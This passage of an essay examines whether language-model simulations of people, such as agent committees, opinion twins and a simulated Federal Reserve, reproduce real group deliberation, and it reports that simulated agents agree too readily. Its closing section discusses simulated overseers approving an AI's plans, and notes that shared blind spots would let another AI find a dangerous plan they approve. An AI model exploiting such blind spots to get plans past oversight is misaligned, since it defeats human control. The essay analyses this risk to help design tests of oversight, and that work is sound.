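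Shao also hid the agents' messages from one another. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so those agents had mostly been giving in to each other. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%. The reasoning-mode agents were copies of one model working on the same puzzle, and they mostly reached the same answer without discussion.

The puzzle is famous, so the model had probably seen the solution. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning agents still agreed in 99% of groups, but in 74% of groups they agreed on a wrong answer.

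The comparison is harder because about a fifth of the human participants never posted anything, while almost every agent did. Depending on how Shao counted the silent participants, between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full agreement. The rate for agent groups was well above that range, but a faithful model of a committee would also have to predict which members will stay silent.

Simulated discussions of opinions go wrong in much the same way. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, collected 697 four-person discussions of controversial subjects and built a twin of each participant from their background and first opinion. They measured private opinions on a six-point scale. During the discussion, the standard deviation within a group fell by an average of 0.10 points among the people and 0.34 among twins running on Llama-3.1-8B. The twins moved too far towards their partners'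 opinions. One participant distrusted the big news organisations throughout, but that person's twin said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

Fine-tuning on other groups' conversations cut the fall to 0.06, close to the human figure. This worked on a small model, so excessive agreement looks like a fault that better training can mostly fix. But a simulated group can match the spread even when the wrong people change their minds, and Chuang and colleagues still found errors in how individuals updated their opinions. These errors were larger when the twins responded to each other's simulated messages than when they responded to messages people had written.

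A single stand-in among real people might be too easy to persuade. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a review of research with groups of language models, describes a study in which agents anonymously joined human discussions. The agents changed their views more often than the people did, and the people were six times as likely to influence one another. If Anna sent such an agent to the traders' meeting, it might agree too readily to what others proposed.

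Other studies suggest that models share opinions as well as a habit of agreeing. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a finding that debating models drift to the left even when researchers assign them opposing identities. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models how they would rule in 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and the models' views were closer together than the justices'. Those models weren't playing particular justices, but anyone who uses one model to emulate nine justices has to overcome this similarity.

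### Are groups easier to predict?

Some people would expect a group to be easier to predict than its members. The members' quirks partly cancel out, and institutions limit what each member can do. A central bank usually moves rates in small steps, a party tells its politicians how to vote, and an appeal court usually either upholds or overturns a ruling.

I think this is right for averages and routine decisions. If the traders' association needs to know roughly how popular Saturday closures would be, independent errors about the baker and the florist hardly matter, and a few real answers can correct a shared bias. If it needs to know whether the committee will renew its insurance, a simple program could probably predict that it will.

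But the rules that help a superintelligence predict a decision also help a forecaster who knows nothing about the members. A program that always predicts no change is right for about two-thirds of the Fed's meetings, even though it uses no information about the people who vote. Accurate forecasts of an institution's decisions are therefore weak evidence that the forecaster could replace the people in it.

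Institutions also constrain their members least when something unusual happens. The largest error in Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation was for the emergency meeting of March 2020, when the Fed cut rates by a full percentage point. Several other large errors were for meetings in 2022, when the Fed was raising rates by 0.75 points at a time. The simulation usually predicted a change in the right direction, but too small a one. These are the meetings where someone would most want to know what these particular twelve people would do.

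The argument is much weaker for approving an AI's plans. Suppose nine copied overseers vote on a dangerous plan that all nine real people would reject, and each copy has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If the errors are independent, a majority of the copies will approve about one such plan in 1,100. If the copies all make the same mistakes, they will approve one in ten. A superintelligence that builds all nine by the same method could easily give them the same blind spots, and another AI looking for a plan they will approve would need to find only one. The real members may share blind spots too, and faithful copies should reproduce those, but the danger comes from any extra ones the modeller adds. A tester can look for these added blind spots by checking whether the copies go wrong on the same questions.

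Excessive agreement is especially dangerous if the rules let any one member block a plan. Such a rule exists so that a ninth person can refuse after eight have said yes, but in today's simulated groups that person tends to go along with the others.

Errors are least likely to cancel out in long deliberation about values. Kazinnik and Sinclair reset their simulation to the real interest rate and previous statement before every meeting. Commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, Holm-Hadulla (2026) of the European Central Bank noted that the simulation was much less accurate without these resets. Seven copied philosophers who deliberate for a century would have no real meetings to reset to. If one of them wrongly gave way in the first week, the other six would spend the rest of the century responding to a concession that the real person never made.
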